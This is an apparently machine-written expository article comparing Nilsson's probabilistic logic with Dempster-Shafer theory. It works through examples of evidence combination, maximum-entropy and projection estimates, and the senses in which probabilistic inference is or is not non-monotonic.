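# Probabilistic Logic and Dempster-Shafer Theory on Extreme Probabilities, Conflicting Evidence and Non-Monotonic Inference

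## The two theories and what it means for inference to be non-monotonic

Probabilistic logic and Dempster-Shafer theory are mathematical theories of reasoning with uncertain information. Each starts with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, and a total weight of 1 to distribute. In probabilistic logic, all the weight goes to single possibilities, and the main problem is to find what the probabilities of some sentences imply about the probability of another. Dempster-Shafer theory also allows weight on a set of possibilities as a whole, and it adds a rule for combining separate bodies of evidence. The hardest cases for both theories are numbers at or near 0 and 1, conflicting evidence, and new information that ought to make a reasoner withdraw a conclusion. Logicians call inference that allows such withdrawals non-monotonic, but people in this debate have used the word for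 different things, which has caused much confusion.

Researchers began comparing the two theories in the 1980s, when artificial intelligence researchers were building expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, and PROSPECTOR, which assessed mineral deposits, both had to handle rules that hold only some of the time. Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty and Incompleteness*, a conference paper from the late 1980s published online much later, complained that the first such systems handled uncertainty with ad hoc methods, if they dealt with it at all. The statistician Arthur Dempster had already worked out the mathematics of an alternative in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer had recast it as a theory of belief in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that hardly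 anyone else took it up until August 1981, when three papers at a conference in Vancouver recommended it for reasoning under uncertainty. One of them, by Jeff Barnett, introduced the name "Dempster-Shafer theory". All three groups had learned of the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student who got his copy from Nils Nilsson of Stanford. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, then generalised ordinary logic so that sentences carry probabilities instead of truth values. Both theories attached an interval of numbers to a statement, and Hunter (2013), in *Dempster-Shafer vs. Probabilistic Logic*, a paper written in 1987, examined how the two are connected.

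### Worlds and probabilities

A world is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence under discussion. For example, the sentences might be A, B and "if A then B", where the conditional is false only when A is true and B is false. Three sentences allow eight assignments, but the values of A and B determine the value of the conditional, so only four assignments are consistent and count as worlds.

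A probability distribution assigns each world a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the numbers assigned to the worlds where it is true. Suppose the world where A and B are both true has probability 0.5, the world where only A is true has 0.2, the world where only B is true has 0.1, and the world where neither is true has 0.2. Then P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6, and the conditional "if A then B" has probability 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8.

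The conditional probability of B given A is something else:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

The conditional probability P(B | A) ignores the worlds where A is false and measures the share of the remaining probability that lies on B. The sentence "if A then B" counts as true in every world where A is false, which is why its probability is higher. Much of the later difficulty with rules that have exceptions comes from treating these two probabilities as interchangeable. Conditional probability is also undefined when P(A) = 0.

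A reasoner seldom knows the probability of every possible world. When it knows the probabilities of only a few sentences, many distributions over the worlds usually fit, so probabilistic entailment gives only a range for the probability of another sentence.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a frame of discernment, written Θ here, which is a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities. They may be worlds in the sense above. A mass function m gives non-negative weights, summing to 1, to subsets of the frame. A subset with positive mass is a focal element. As Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, explains the idea, the mass m(A) is the part of a person's belief that supports A and, for want of information, supports nothing more specific. Two further quantities come from the masses by addition:

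Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass committed to A. Plausibility, Pl(A), also includes mass that could still move to A. When the empty set has no mass, Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A). If every focal element contains just one possibility, belief and plausibility are equal and give an ordinary probability distribution.

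Gordon and Shortliffe's *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* introduced the theory to builders of medical systems with the example of a patient whose jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A physician with no evidence about which it is could give each diagnosis a probability of 0.25, or could put all the mass on the frame Θ, the set of all four diagnoses. The second option, m(Θ) = 1, is the vacuous belief function.

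| Proposition | Equal chances: Bel and Pl | No evidence: Bel and Pl |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Not hepatitis | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 |

A physician who gives four possible diagnoses equal probability must hold that hepatitis is three times as likely to be absent as present. Gordon and Shortliffe object that the evidence does not contain that much information. The vacuous belief function avoids this problem by assigning zero belief to both hepatitis and its absence.

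Smets argues that total ignorance must look like this. Someone writes three propositions on three slips of paper, and you know only that exactly one is true. By symmetry, each deserves the same belief, α. You also have no more reason to believe the third than to believe "the first or the second", so that disjunction gets α too. But belief in a disjunction of exclusive propositions is at least the sum of the separate beliefs, so α ≥ 2α and α must be 0. No probability distribution can satisfy those equalities. A defender of equal chances will reject the second step because two slips out of three are a better bet than one. Whether one accepts the argument depends on whether one takes belief to be a guide to betting or a measure of how much the available evidence supports a proposition.

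Smets's murder case involves the same choice. You start with equal belief that the killer was a man or a woman, and then a witness you consider 70 per cent reliable testifies that it was a man. A probabilist calculates the probability that the killer was a man as 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Smets assigns 0.7 to "male" and the remaining 0.3 to the whole frame, so belief in "male" is 0.7 and its plausibility is 1. He considers the probabilist's extra 0.15 irrelevant unless a random process actually picked the killer from a population that was half male.

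Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, reads Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence suffices to prove A, which is not an estimate of how probable A is. He doubts that people often want that number. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, and would less naturally ask how likely it is that the component *must* be faulty because there is no other explanation. Users of belief functions also don't all interpret them the same way. Smets lists several models called Dempster-Shafer, including one that treats Bel as a lower bound on an unknown probability, and blames the shared name for many of the errors in the literature.

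### Combining evidence

Dempster's rule merges two mass functions, m₁ and m₂, that stand for independent bodies of evidence on the same frame. Multiply each mass in the one by each mass in the other and give the product to the intersection of the two sets. Some pairs of sets may have no possibility in common, and the total of their products is the conflict, K. The rule discards that amount and rescales the rest:

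K = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C empty

m₁₂(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K), for non-empty A

When K = 1 nothing is left to rescale, and the rule gives no answer.

In a mild case, one finding supports A to degree 0.6 and an independent finding supports A to degree 0.5. Each leaves its remaining mass on the frame.

| | A (0.5) | Θ (0.5) |
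|---|---|---|
| **A (0.6)** | A: 0.30 | A: 0.30 |
| **Θ (0.4)** | A: 0.20 | Θ: 0.20 |

No pair has an empty intersection, so K = 0, and the combined masses are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on Θ. The mass on A can also be found by multiplying the uncommitted parts, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and subtracting the result from 1. Shafer points out that George Hooper, a bishop, had this rule in the seventeenth century for two witnesses who testify to the same event.

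Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence being combined are independent. Counting the 0.6 finding twice raises belief to 0.84, even though nobody has learned anything new. Critics complained that Shafer relied on intuition and gave no definition of independence. He replied that conditioning a probability on what one has learned needs the same sort of intuitive judgement.

Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundice case combines three findings. The first supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6. The second counts against hepatitis, which puts 0.7 on the set of the other three diagnoses. The two sets overlap only in cirrhosis, which receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, although neither finding singled it out. Of the remaining mass, 0.18 is on "hepatitis or cirrhosis", 0.28 on "not hepatitis" and 0.12 on the whole frame. The third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. It conflicts with the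 mass on cirrhosis and "not hepatitis", and the conflict is 0.8 × (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.56. Hepatitis receives 0.8 × (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.24, which rescaling raises to 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55. Rescaling discards the conflicting mass, more than half of the total, and the final figures do not show this loss.

Smets leaves out the division partly for that reason. In his unnormalised version of the rule, hepatitis keeps its 0.24 and the 0.56 stays on the empty set, where it measures how much the sources disagree. Mass on the empty set can also be a hint that the frame omits the true possibility. Shafer's original theory forbids such mass.

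Dempster conditioning is the special case in which the new evidence puts mass 1 on a single proposition B. Every old mass moves to the part of its set that lies inside B, and the rule discards and rescales as before. The result, for any B whose plausibility is above 0, is

Bel(A | B) = [Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)] / [1 − Bel(not-B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B)

The formula for plausibility has the same form as conditional probability, and the two operations are identical when all masses are on single worlds. They can differ when masses are on larger sets. Suppose the murder case has only two male suspects, Phil and Tom, so that the testimony puts 0.7 on the pair. If you then learn that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 passes to Tom. Smets's version is called the transferable belief model because of such transfers. In the unnormalised version, the mass on the empty set after conditioning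 on B equals your earlier belief in not-B.

### Three questions under one word

Classical logic has the property of Monotony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines as follows: if a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it also follows from every larger set that includes them. An inference relation is non-monotonic when this fails in at least one case. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, remark that researchers had nearly always described the subject by the property it lacks. This may partly explain why so many different things have been called non-monotonic.

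Strictly, inference is non-monotonic if adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion. Grosof (2013), in *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, another conference paper of the 1980s, observes that people call probabilistic reasoning non-monotonic "rather loosely", and shows that probabilistic logic is monotonic in this sense. His example is a rowdy man named Igor. The probability that Igor has more than three drinks is 0.3, and the probability that he fights if he does is 0.6. He therefore fights with probability at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and at most 0.88, since the premises don't give the probability that he fights when he has three drinks or fewer. If we add the premise that this probability is 0.2, the range shrinks to a single value, 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. The earlier conclusion that the probability is at least 0.18 is still true. New premises can narrow the range but cannot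 extend it beyond its earlier limits.

Grosof contrasts this with the example of a car maker, Neptune, one in ten of whose cars breaks down within the first 1,000 miles. The axioms of probability allow the figure for Neptune's Triton model to be anything between 0 and 1. Most people would assume it is 0.1, then drop that assumption if they learned it is 0.05. The added premise makes them withdraw a conclusion that they drew from a principle outside the axioms, that a subclass inherits the figure for its class unless there is information to the contrary. Pearl makes a related criticism of belief functions, whose theory he calls one of "randomized monotonic logic".

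Whether a degree of belief can go down is a separate question, and plainly it can. If you learn that Igor is sober tonight, your probability for a fight drops from 0.32 to 0.2. In the jaundice case, the third finding lowers belief in cirrhosis from 0.42 to 0.19. Igor's case doesn't require giving up a premise or anything that followed from one, because the distribution that gave 0.32 for an arbitrary evening already gave 0.2 for a sober one. Learning that he is sober means conditioning on that fact. Adding "the probability that he drinks is 0" to the premises would contradict the existing premise that it is 0.3.

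People do not keep track of a probability for everything. When a sentence is probable enough, they accept it, meaning that they believe it and plan on it. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, which also dates from the 1980s, reserves the name "probabilistic inference" for this step and calls Nilsson's calculations strictly deductive. Suppose you accept any sentence with a probability of at least 0.9. You hear that Tweety is a bird, the probability that she flies is 0.95, and you accept that she flies. Then you hear that she is a penguin, the probability falls to 0.01, and you have to withdraw the sentence. Kyburg considers this inference clearly non-monotonic, and it is, as a relation between evidence and accepted sentences. But the probability has to fall below the threshold. If it had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.95, you would still accept that she flies.

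Many arguments about whether probability or belief functions are "non-monotonic" make no progress because one side is talking about premises and the other about numbers or accepted sentences.

### The penguin rules

Tweety belongs to the standard test case of the field, which consists of three rules:

- Birds normally fly.
- Penguins normally do not fly.
- Penguins are birds.

The two rules about flying, "penguins normally do not fly" and "birds normally fly", are default rules, meaning that they have exceptions. The rule that penguins are birds has none. If the flying rules had none either, no penguin could exist, since it would both fly and not fly. How far each default falls short of certainty therefore matters a great deal. As conditional probabilities, the defaults mean that a penguin does not fly with probability 1 − ε1 and a bird flies with probability 1 − ε2, where ε1 and ε2 are the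 shortfalls.

Tweety is a penguin, and so a bird. The default that birds fly supports the conclusion that she flies, and the default that penguins don't fly supports the conclusion that she doesn't. Nearly everyone expects that she doesn't, because penguins are a kind of bird and the narrower class should override the wider one. If instead all birds were penguins and only some penguins were birds, the expectation would reverse. To get the case right for the right reason, a formal theory therefore has to use the rule that penguins are birds. Pearl argues that belief functions cannot do this, though others have disputed his claim.

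## What the probabilities of some sentences imply about another

In classical logic, A and "if A then B" together entail B, an inference known as modus ponens. Nilsson asked what can be inferred about the probability of the conclusion when the premises are uncertain. For example, if A has probability 0.6 and "if A then B" has probability 0.8, the probability of B can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

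### Nilsson's procedure

The first step is to list the worlds. Nilsson uses a tree that branches on the truth or falsity of one sentence at a time, and abandons a branch as soon as its values contradict each other. Four branches survive for A, "if A then B" and B. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and an extra row for a sentence that is true in every world, they form a matrix:

| | Both A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither |
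|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If A then B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Probability of the world* | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |

Each row of 1s and 0s yields an equation for the probability of its sentence. The rows above the one for B give

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1

p₁ + p₂ = 0.6

p₁ + p₃ + p₄ = 0.8

It follows that p₂ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.4 and p₃ + p₄ = 0.4. The row for B then gives P(B) = p₁ + p₃ = 0.4 + p₃. Since p₃ can range from 0 to 0.4, P(B) can range from 0.4 to 0.8. Bacchus (2013), in *Lp*, uses the same numbers and notes that these bounds follow from the laws of probability alone. In larger problems, linear programming gives the range by minimising and then maximising the probability of the target sentence subject to the equations.

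The same steps with arbitrary numbers give Nilsson's general bounds for modus ponens:

P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(if A then B)

The width of this range is 1 − P(A), because the conditional places no restriction on B in worlds where A is false. The probabilities of the premises also restrict each other. The conditional is false only in worlds where A is true, so P(A) must be at least 1 − P(if A then B). For example, a probability of 0.6 for A is inconsistent with a probability of 0.3 for the conditional.

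The upper bound depends on the form of the inference. For example, "some animal in this zoo is a penguin" and "every penguin in this zoo is ill" entail "some animal in this zoo is ill". Nilsson's lower bound for this pattern is the sum of the two premises' probabilities minus 1. His upper bound is 1, not the probability of the general rule, since some animal may be ill even if the rule about penguins is false.

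With n sentences there can be as many as 2ⁿ worlds, so Nilsson thought the exact method impractical for even a dozen or so sentences. Haddawy and Frisch (2013), in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, a paper from the 1980s, add that finding the consistent assignments is NP-complete in propositional logic, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In first-order logic, which has "every" and "some", the problem is undecidable, so Nilsson's procedure may never get as far as setting up its equations. Snow (2013) allows a third truth value, "don't care", which can greatly reduce the number of variables in many problems without changing the solutions.

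Haddawy and Frisch do without the list of worlds. They start with the range from 0 to 1 for the target sentence and apply rules of inference that each yield an interval. For example, if P(A) is between x and y and P(if A then B) is between u and v, then P(B) is between max(0, x + u − 1) and v. The target's probability must be in every interval, and therefore in their intersection. Suppose we add to the modus ponens example a sentence C with probability 0.75, and "if C then B" with probability 0.8. The new pair puts P(B) between 0.55 and 0.8, and the old pair put it between 0.4 and 0.8, so the intersection is 0.55 to 0.8. A reasoner can stop at any time and still have a correct, though possibly wide, interval.

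### How uncertainty adds up

The lower bound for modus ponens is a special case of a general theorem. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), define the uncertainty of a sentence as the probability that it is false. The theorem is that the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

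If an inference is valid, at least one premise is false in every world where the conclusion is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that some premise is false, which is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. In the modus ponens example, the uncertainties are 0.4 and 0.2, so B has an uncertainty of at most 0.6 and a probability of at least 0.4.

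If two premises each have probability 0.99, any conclusion they entail has probability at least 0.98. With ten such premises the lower bound is 0.9, and with a hundred it is 0. A lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner reaches this bound of 0. "Ticket 1 will lose" has probability 0.99, and so does the corresponding sentence for every other ticket, but together they entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine stress that the large number of premises is essential to this paradox. If a hundred such premises were independent, they would all be true with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so their conclusion would have at least that probability. But independence is an additional assumption, and the lottery violates it.

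Kane (1992) proves in *Reasoning with Uncertainty Using Nilsson's Probabilistic Logic and the Maximum Entropy Formalism* that, for a rule "if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ then B", B's probability is at most the rule's probability. It is at least the rule's probability minus the sum of the conditions' uncertainties (1 minus each condition's probability), or 0 if that is negative. Haddawy and Frisch give the same bounds. With three conditions at 0.9 each and the rule at 0.95, B's probability can already be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95.

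All the inferences so far have been deductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* agrees with Adams and Levine that probability logic is entirely deductive. But a range such as 0.4 to 0.8 is often too wide to act on. Nilsson also proposed two ways of choosing a single number, maximum entropy and projection.

### Maximum entropy and projection

The entropy of a distribution is

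H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

with one term for each world. It is highest when all worlds are equally probable and 0 when one world has all the probability. The maximum-entropy solution is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the premises. It is also the closest one to uniform, as *Probabilistic Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCP* (2016) explains, if one measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

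In the modus ponens example, the premises determine p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.2, but not how the remaining 0.4 is divided between p₃ and p₄. Entropy is highest with an equal split, p₃ = p₄ = 0.2, which gives P(B) = p₁ + p₃ = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

For less obvious cases, Nilsson uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. Each premise gets a factor, as does the sentence that is always true, and a world's probability is the product of the factors of the sentences true in it. Here the factor is 0.1 for the always-true sentence and 2 for each of the premises, A and "if A then B". The world where A and B are both true gets 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and each of the other worlds gets 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The world where only B is true and the world where neither is true must have equal probabilities because the same premises are true in both.

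Finding the factors usually takes repeated approximation. *Maximum Entropy in Nilsson's Probabilistic Logic* (Kane, 1989) gives an algorithm that computes the answer directly for a single rule with any number of conditions. It counts two worlds as one if they differ only in whether B is true. In Kane's later tests with five conditions, the new method took 0.03 seconds, compared with 475 seconds for the old one.

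Projection works on the rows of the matrix. B's row is (1, 0, 1, 0). If it were a weighted sum of the rows above it, P(B) would be the same weighted sum of their probabilities, and there would be no range. It isn't, so Nilsson takes the weighted sum that comes closest to it in ordinary Euclidean distance. The weights are −½ for the row that is always true, ½ for A and 1 for "if A then B", and they produce the row (1, 0, ½, ½). Applied to the probabilities, they give

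−½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.6

Both methods give 0.6, which is also the midpoint of the range. Nilsson showed that they agree for modus ponens whatever the premises' probabilities, and left open when they agree in general. McLeish (1988), in *A Note on Probabilistic Logic*, answered with conditions on the matrices and vectors that one can test without computing either solution. Two years later, publishing as Mary Deutsch-McLeish, she returned to the question in *An investigation of the general solution to entailment in probabilistic logic* (1990) and described the complete family of solutions to an entailment problem. For modus ponens with the numbers above, that family consists of the distributions

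(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) + t × (0, 0, 1, −1), for t between −0.2 and 0.2

The value t = 0 gives the maximum-entropy solution.

Here, subtracting the projected row from the target's own row gives (0, 0, ½, −½). The two methods agree exactly when the entries of the difference, each multiplied by the maximum-entropy probability of its world, add up to 0. In this case the sum is ½ × 0.2 − ½ × 0.2 = 0, so they agree.

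Suppose you know P(A) and P(B) and want the probability of "A and B". As *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (2013) points out, maximum entropy gives P(A) × P(B), as if A and B were independent. Projection gives ½P(A) + ½P(B) − ¼. The two results are equal only when A or B has probability 0.5.

| P(A) and P(B) | Range for "A and B" | Maximum entropy | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
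| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Projection can therefore produce a number outside the permitted range, or even a negative one. It is least accurate at certainty, where the answer is fully determined. The maximum-entropy value is always within the range because it comes from an actual probability distribution.

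In *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994) defend the maximum entropy estimate by counting. They treat every arrangement of properties among the members of a large population as equally likely. Most arrangements that fit the premises then have close to the maximum entropy. In a population of 1,000, for example, 400 individuals might have both properties A and B, 200 only A, and each of the other 400 either only B or neither. About 95 per cent of the ways of dividing those 400 put between 180 and 220 of them in "only B", so that between 58 and 62 per cent of the population has B. Grove and colleagues prove their result for properties of single individuals, and suspect that maximum entropy has no role once the premises mention relations between individuals. The argument also assumes that all arrangements are equally likely, so someone who rejected equal chances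 for the four diagnoses in the jaundice case would have the same objection here.

Kane dislikes the equal split between "only B" and "neither" because it adds information that may not be true. He compares two applications of the rule "if A₁ and A₂ then B". In the first, both conditions have probability 0.9999 and the rule has 0.5. In the second, both conditions have probability 0.0001 and the rule has 1. Nilsson's method gives B a probability of about 0.5 in both. In the first case, B's probability must be between 0.4998 and 0.5. In the second, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the 0.5 comes only from the equal split. Kane would rather ask an expert how probable B is when the conditions fail. In the modus ponens example, if the expert's answer is x, then P(B) = 0.4 + 0.4x.

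Guessing the midpoint of a sentence's possible probability range minimizes the largest possible error. Maximum entropy gives the midpoint for modus ponens, but for the conjunction of two sentences that each have probability 0.9, it gives 0.81, near the bottom of the range from 0.8 to 0.9. That estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.09, while the midpoint, 0.85, could be wrong by at most 0.05. For this reason, *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* concludes that maximum entropy is not an especially low-risk approximation for conjunctions.

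### Certain premises and contradictory premises

When every premise has probability 1, all the probability is on worlds where all the premises are true. A sentence that follows from the premises is true in all those worlds, so it has probability 1, and a sentence whose negation follows has probability 0. If neither the sentence nor its negation follows, the sentence is true in some of those worlds and false in others, and its probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Classical logic is therefore a special case of Nilsson's probabilistic logic.

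Maximum entropy makes a sentence certain only if the given probabilities already do. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) proves, for its system of probabilistic rules, that the maximum-entropy solution gives a world probability 0 only if every other solution does too. So if a sentence's probability can range from 0 to 1, its maximum-entropy value is strictly between 0 and 1.

Contradictory premises cannot all have probability 1. If A and not-A both did, their probabilities would add up to 2, so no distribution satisfies the premises and the range for the conclusion is empty. Dempster's rule, by contrast, still gives an answer when two bodies of evidence conflict, unless the conflict is total. Premises can also be inconsistent when none of them is certain. Suppose C has probability 0.9 and "if C then B" has probability 0.95, which puts B between 0.85 and 0.95, while the premises about A put B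 between 0.4 and 0.8. These intervals don't overlap, so Haddawy and Frisch's method would identify the premises as inconsistent but would not try to reconcile them. Nilsson suggests adjusting the probabilities to a nearby consistent set, perhaps changing the user's more than the expert's.

Adams and Levine's theorem shows how far contradictory sentences must be from certainty. A contradiction has uncertainty 1, so if a set of premises entails a contradiction, the premises' uncertainties must add up to at least 1. For example, A, "if A then B" and not-B cannot all be true, so they can each have probability 2/3 but cannot all have a probability above 2/3.

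The theorem also shows what goes wrong if we treat the penguin rules as plain conditional sentences. Suppose "if Tweety is a penguin, she is a bird" has probability 1, "if Tweety is a bird, she flies" has 0.95, and "if Tweety is a penguin, she does not fly" has 0.99. Together these sentences entail that Tweety is not a penguin, so the probability that she is one is at most 0 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If we add the premise that she is certainly a penguin, no assignment of probabilities satisfies all the premises. We can instead condition on her being a penguin if that has positive probability, but then the probability that she flies can be anything from 0 to 1, since the few worlds where she is a penguin might all be ones where she flies. Logics of defaults avoid this by making the conditional probabilities close to 1, rather than the probabilities of conditional sentences.

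### What happens when premises are added

As in Igor's case, adding premises can only narrow a sentence's range of probabilities or leave it unchanged. To prove this, let M be the set of distributions that satisfy the original premises, and let M′ be the set that satisfy those premises and some new ones. Every distribution in M′ is also in M, so any probability the sentence has under a distribution in M′ was already in its original range. Nilsson makes the same observation in reply to people who hoped to get non-monotonic reasoning from probabilistic deduction.

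Adding the premise that "not-A and B" has probability 0 to the modus ponens example makes p₃ = 0 and shrinks the range for the probability of B from 0.4–0.8 to the single value 0.4. The earlier conclusion that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.8 is still true, because probabilistic entailment is monotonic. Inference by maximum entropy is non-monotonic. Its value for B moves from 0.6 to 0.4, so anyone who had concluded that B has probability 0.6 must withdraw that conclusion, although none of the original premises has changed.

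| Premise added to P(A) = 0.6 and P(if A then B) = 0.8 | Range for B | Maximum-entropy value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| P(B) is at least 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| P(B) is at least 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.65 |
| P(not-A and B) = 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A reasoner has to give up a maximum-entropy conclusion only when new information rules out the distribution it came from. Adding the premise that P(B) is at least 0.5, for example, leaves the value unchanged, because the old maximum-entropy distribution satisfies that premise. That distribution had the highest entropy in the larger set of distributions, so it still has the highest in the smaller set that the new premise allows.

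Conditioning on a fact, unlike adding a premise, can widen the range of possible probabilities. B's probability starts between 0.4 and 0.8. If you learn that A is true, it becomes 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67, but if you learn that A is false, it becomes p₃ / 0.4, which can be anything from 0 to 1. This is consistent with the proof above, because P(B) and P(B | not-A) are different quantities, and the premises never restricted the second. Nilsson also handles uncertain information about A, by taking a weighted average of these two results. If new evidence about the case at hand makes A 0.9 probable, B's probability is 0.9 × 0.67 plus 0.1 times its probability when A is false, which gives a range from 0.6 to 0.7.

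Grosof derives the monotonicity of probabilistic logic from that of ordinary logic. He writes statements such as "P(A) = 0.6" as premises in an ordinary two-valued logic and adds the axioms of probability as further premises. Every conclusion is then an ordinary deduction, which no new premise can undo. So when the premises put lower bounds on conditional probabilities, adding a premise never reduces any lower bound. This also covers upper bounds, because an upper bound on the probability of a sentence gives a lower bound on the probability of its negation.

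On this account, any non-monotonic reasoning with probabilities needs a principle beyond the axioms. Grosof calls conclusions that depend on such a principle "soft" and those that follow from the axioms alone "hard". One such principle is the inheritance of probabilities. In the Neptune example, one Neptune in ten breaks down early, but only one Triton in twenty. The axioms allow any probability from 0 to 1 that a Triton station wagon will break down early. Grosof's principle is to use the most specific class for which there is hard information, so the wagon inherits 0.05 from Tritons and not 0.1 from Neptunes. An actual figure for Triton wagons would override the inherited one.

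Grosof then restates the principle in terms of irrelevance. Giving the wagon 0.05 assumes that, among Tritons, being a wagon makes no difference to the chance of a breakdown. Giving it 0.1 assumes that, among Neptunes, being a Triton wagon makes no difference. These assumptions cannot both be true when Tritons and Neptunes have different breakdown probabilities, and the one about the narrower class takes priority. In general, he assumes as much conditional independence as the hard information permits. This approach also applies to evidence that does not form a chain of narrower and narrower classes. Systems such as PROSPECTOR had built-in independence assumptions that could contradict each other or the data. Grosof would make the same assumptions by default and drop them wherever they lead to a contradiction. He sketched a way to do this in an existing non-monotonic logic, but had not proved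 that it worked.

Maximum entropy often gives the same answers. Given only the figure for Neptunes, it also assigns 0.1 to Tritons, and it gives Triton wagons 0.05 once the figure for Tritons is among the premises. Grosof objects that it assumes both that things are independent unless the premises connect them and that possibilities are equally probable unless the premises distinguish them. With no premises, maximum entropy makes every world equally probable, while Grosof's principle assumes only independence and can leave a range. Assuming equal probabilities can have odd effects. With no premises about A and B, maximum entropy gives A a probability of 1/2. If we then add that "if A then B" is certain, three worlds remain with 1/3 each, and A drops to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about A except what would follow from it. Grosof doesn't settle which independence assumptions a reasoner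 should make, but he reports that making all of them is often undesirable. McLeish tried to get default reasoning from Nilsson's model in a different way, by adding inconsistent worlds, and reconsidered that attempt in *Nilsson's Probabilistic Entailment Extended to Dempster-Shafer Theory*.

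## Extending probabilistic entailment to belief functions

Nilsson's method gives no answer when no distribution over consistent worlds satisfies the premises, and rules with exceptions easily produce such premises. In the 1980s, Su-shing Chen and Mary McLeish tried to loosen this restriction by extending probabilistic entailment to belief functions and allowing inconsistent assignments of truth values. The results this extension can achieve depend on how belief functions relate to the sets of distributions Nilsson used.

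### Belief functions as sets of distributions

A mass function does not specify how the mass on a set is divided among its worlds. Each way of dividing it gives a probability distribution, so one mass function corresponds to a set of distributions. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from the 1980s, states the condition for belonging to this set of distributions: Bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Pl(A) for every proposition A. For each A, some distribution in the set reaches each bound. P(A) is lowest when all the mass that can go to worlds outside A goes there, which leaves only the mass on sets contained in A, namely Bel(A). Assigning as much mass as possible to worlds in A gives Pl(A).

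The modus ponens example, with 0.6 for A and 0.8 for "if A then B", fits this description exactly. The matching mass function puts 0.4 on the world where A and B are both true, 0.2 on the world where only A is true, and 0.4 on the pair of worlds where A is false. It gives Bel(B) = 0.4 and Pl(B) = 0.8, the endpoints of Nilsson's range.

Not every entailment problem can be rewritten like this. Grosof (2013), in *An Inequality Paradigm for Probabilistic Knowledge*, which also dates from the 1980s, points out that every belief function amounts to a set of probability bounds, but that some sets of bounds match no belief function. His counterexample came from John Lowrance. Exactly one of A, B and C is true, and the bounds are

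P(A or B) ≥ 0.3, P(A or C) ≥ 0.4, P(B or C) ≥ 0.5

Each of A, B and C could have probability 0 without violating these bounds, so a matching belief function must put no mass on any of them alone. All the belief in "A or B" must then be mass on that pair, and likewise for the other two pairs. The three masses would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2.

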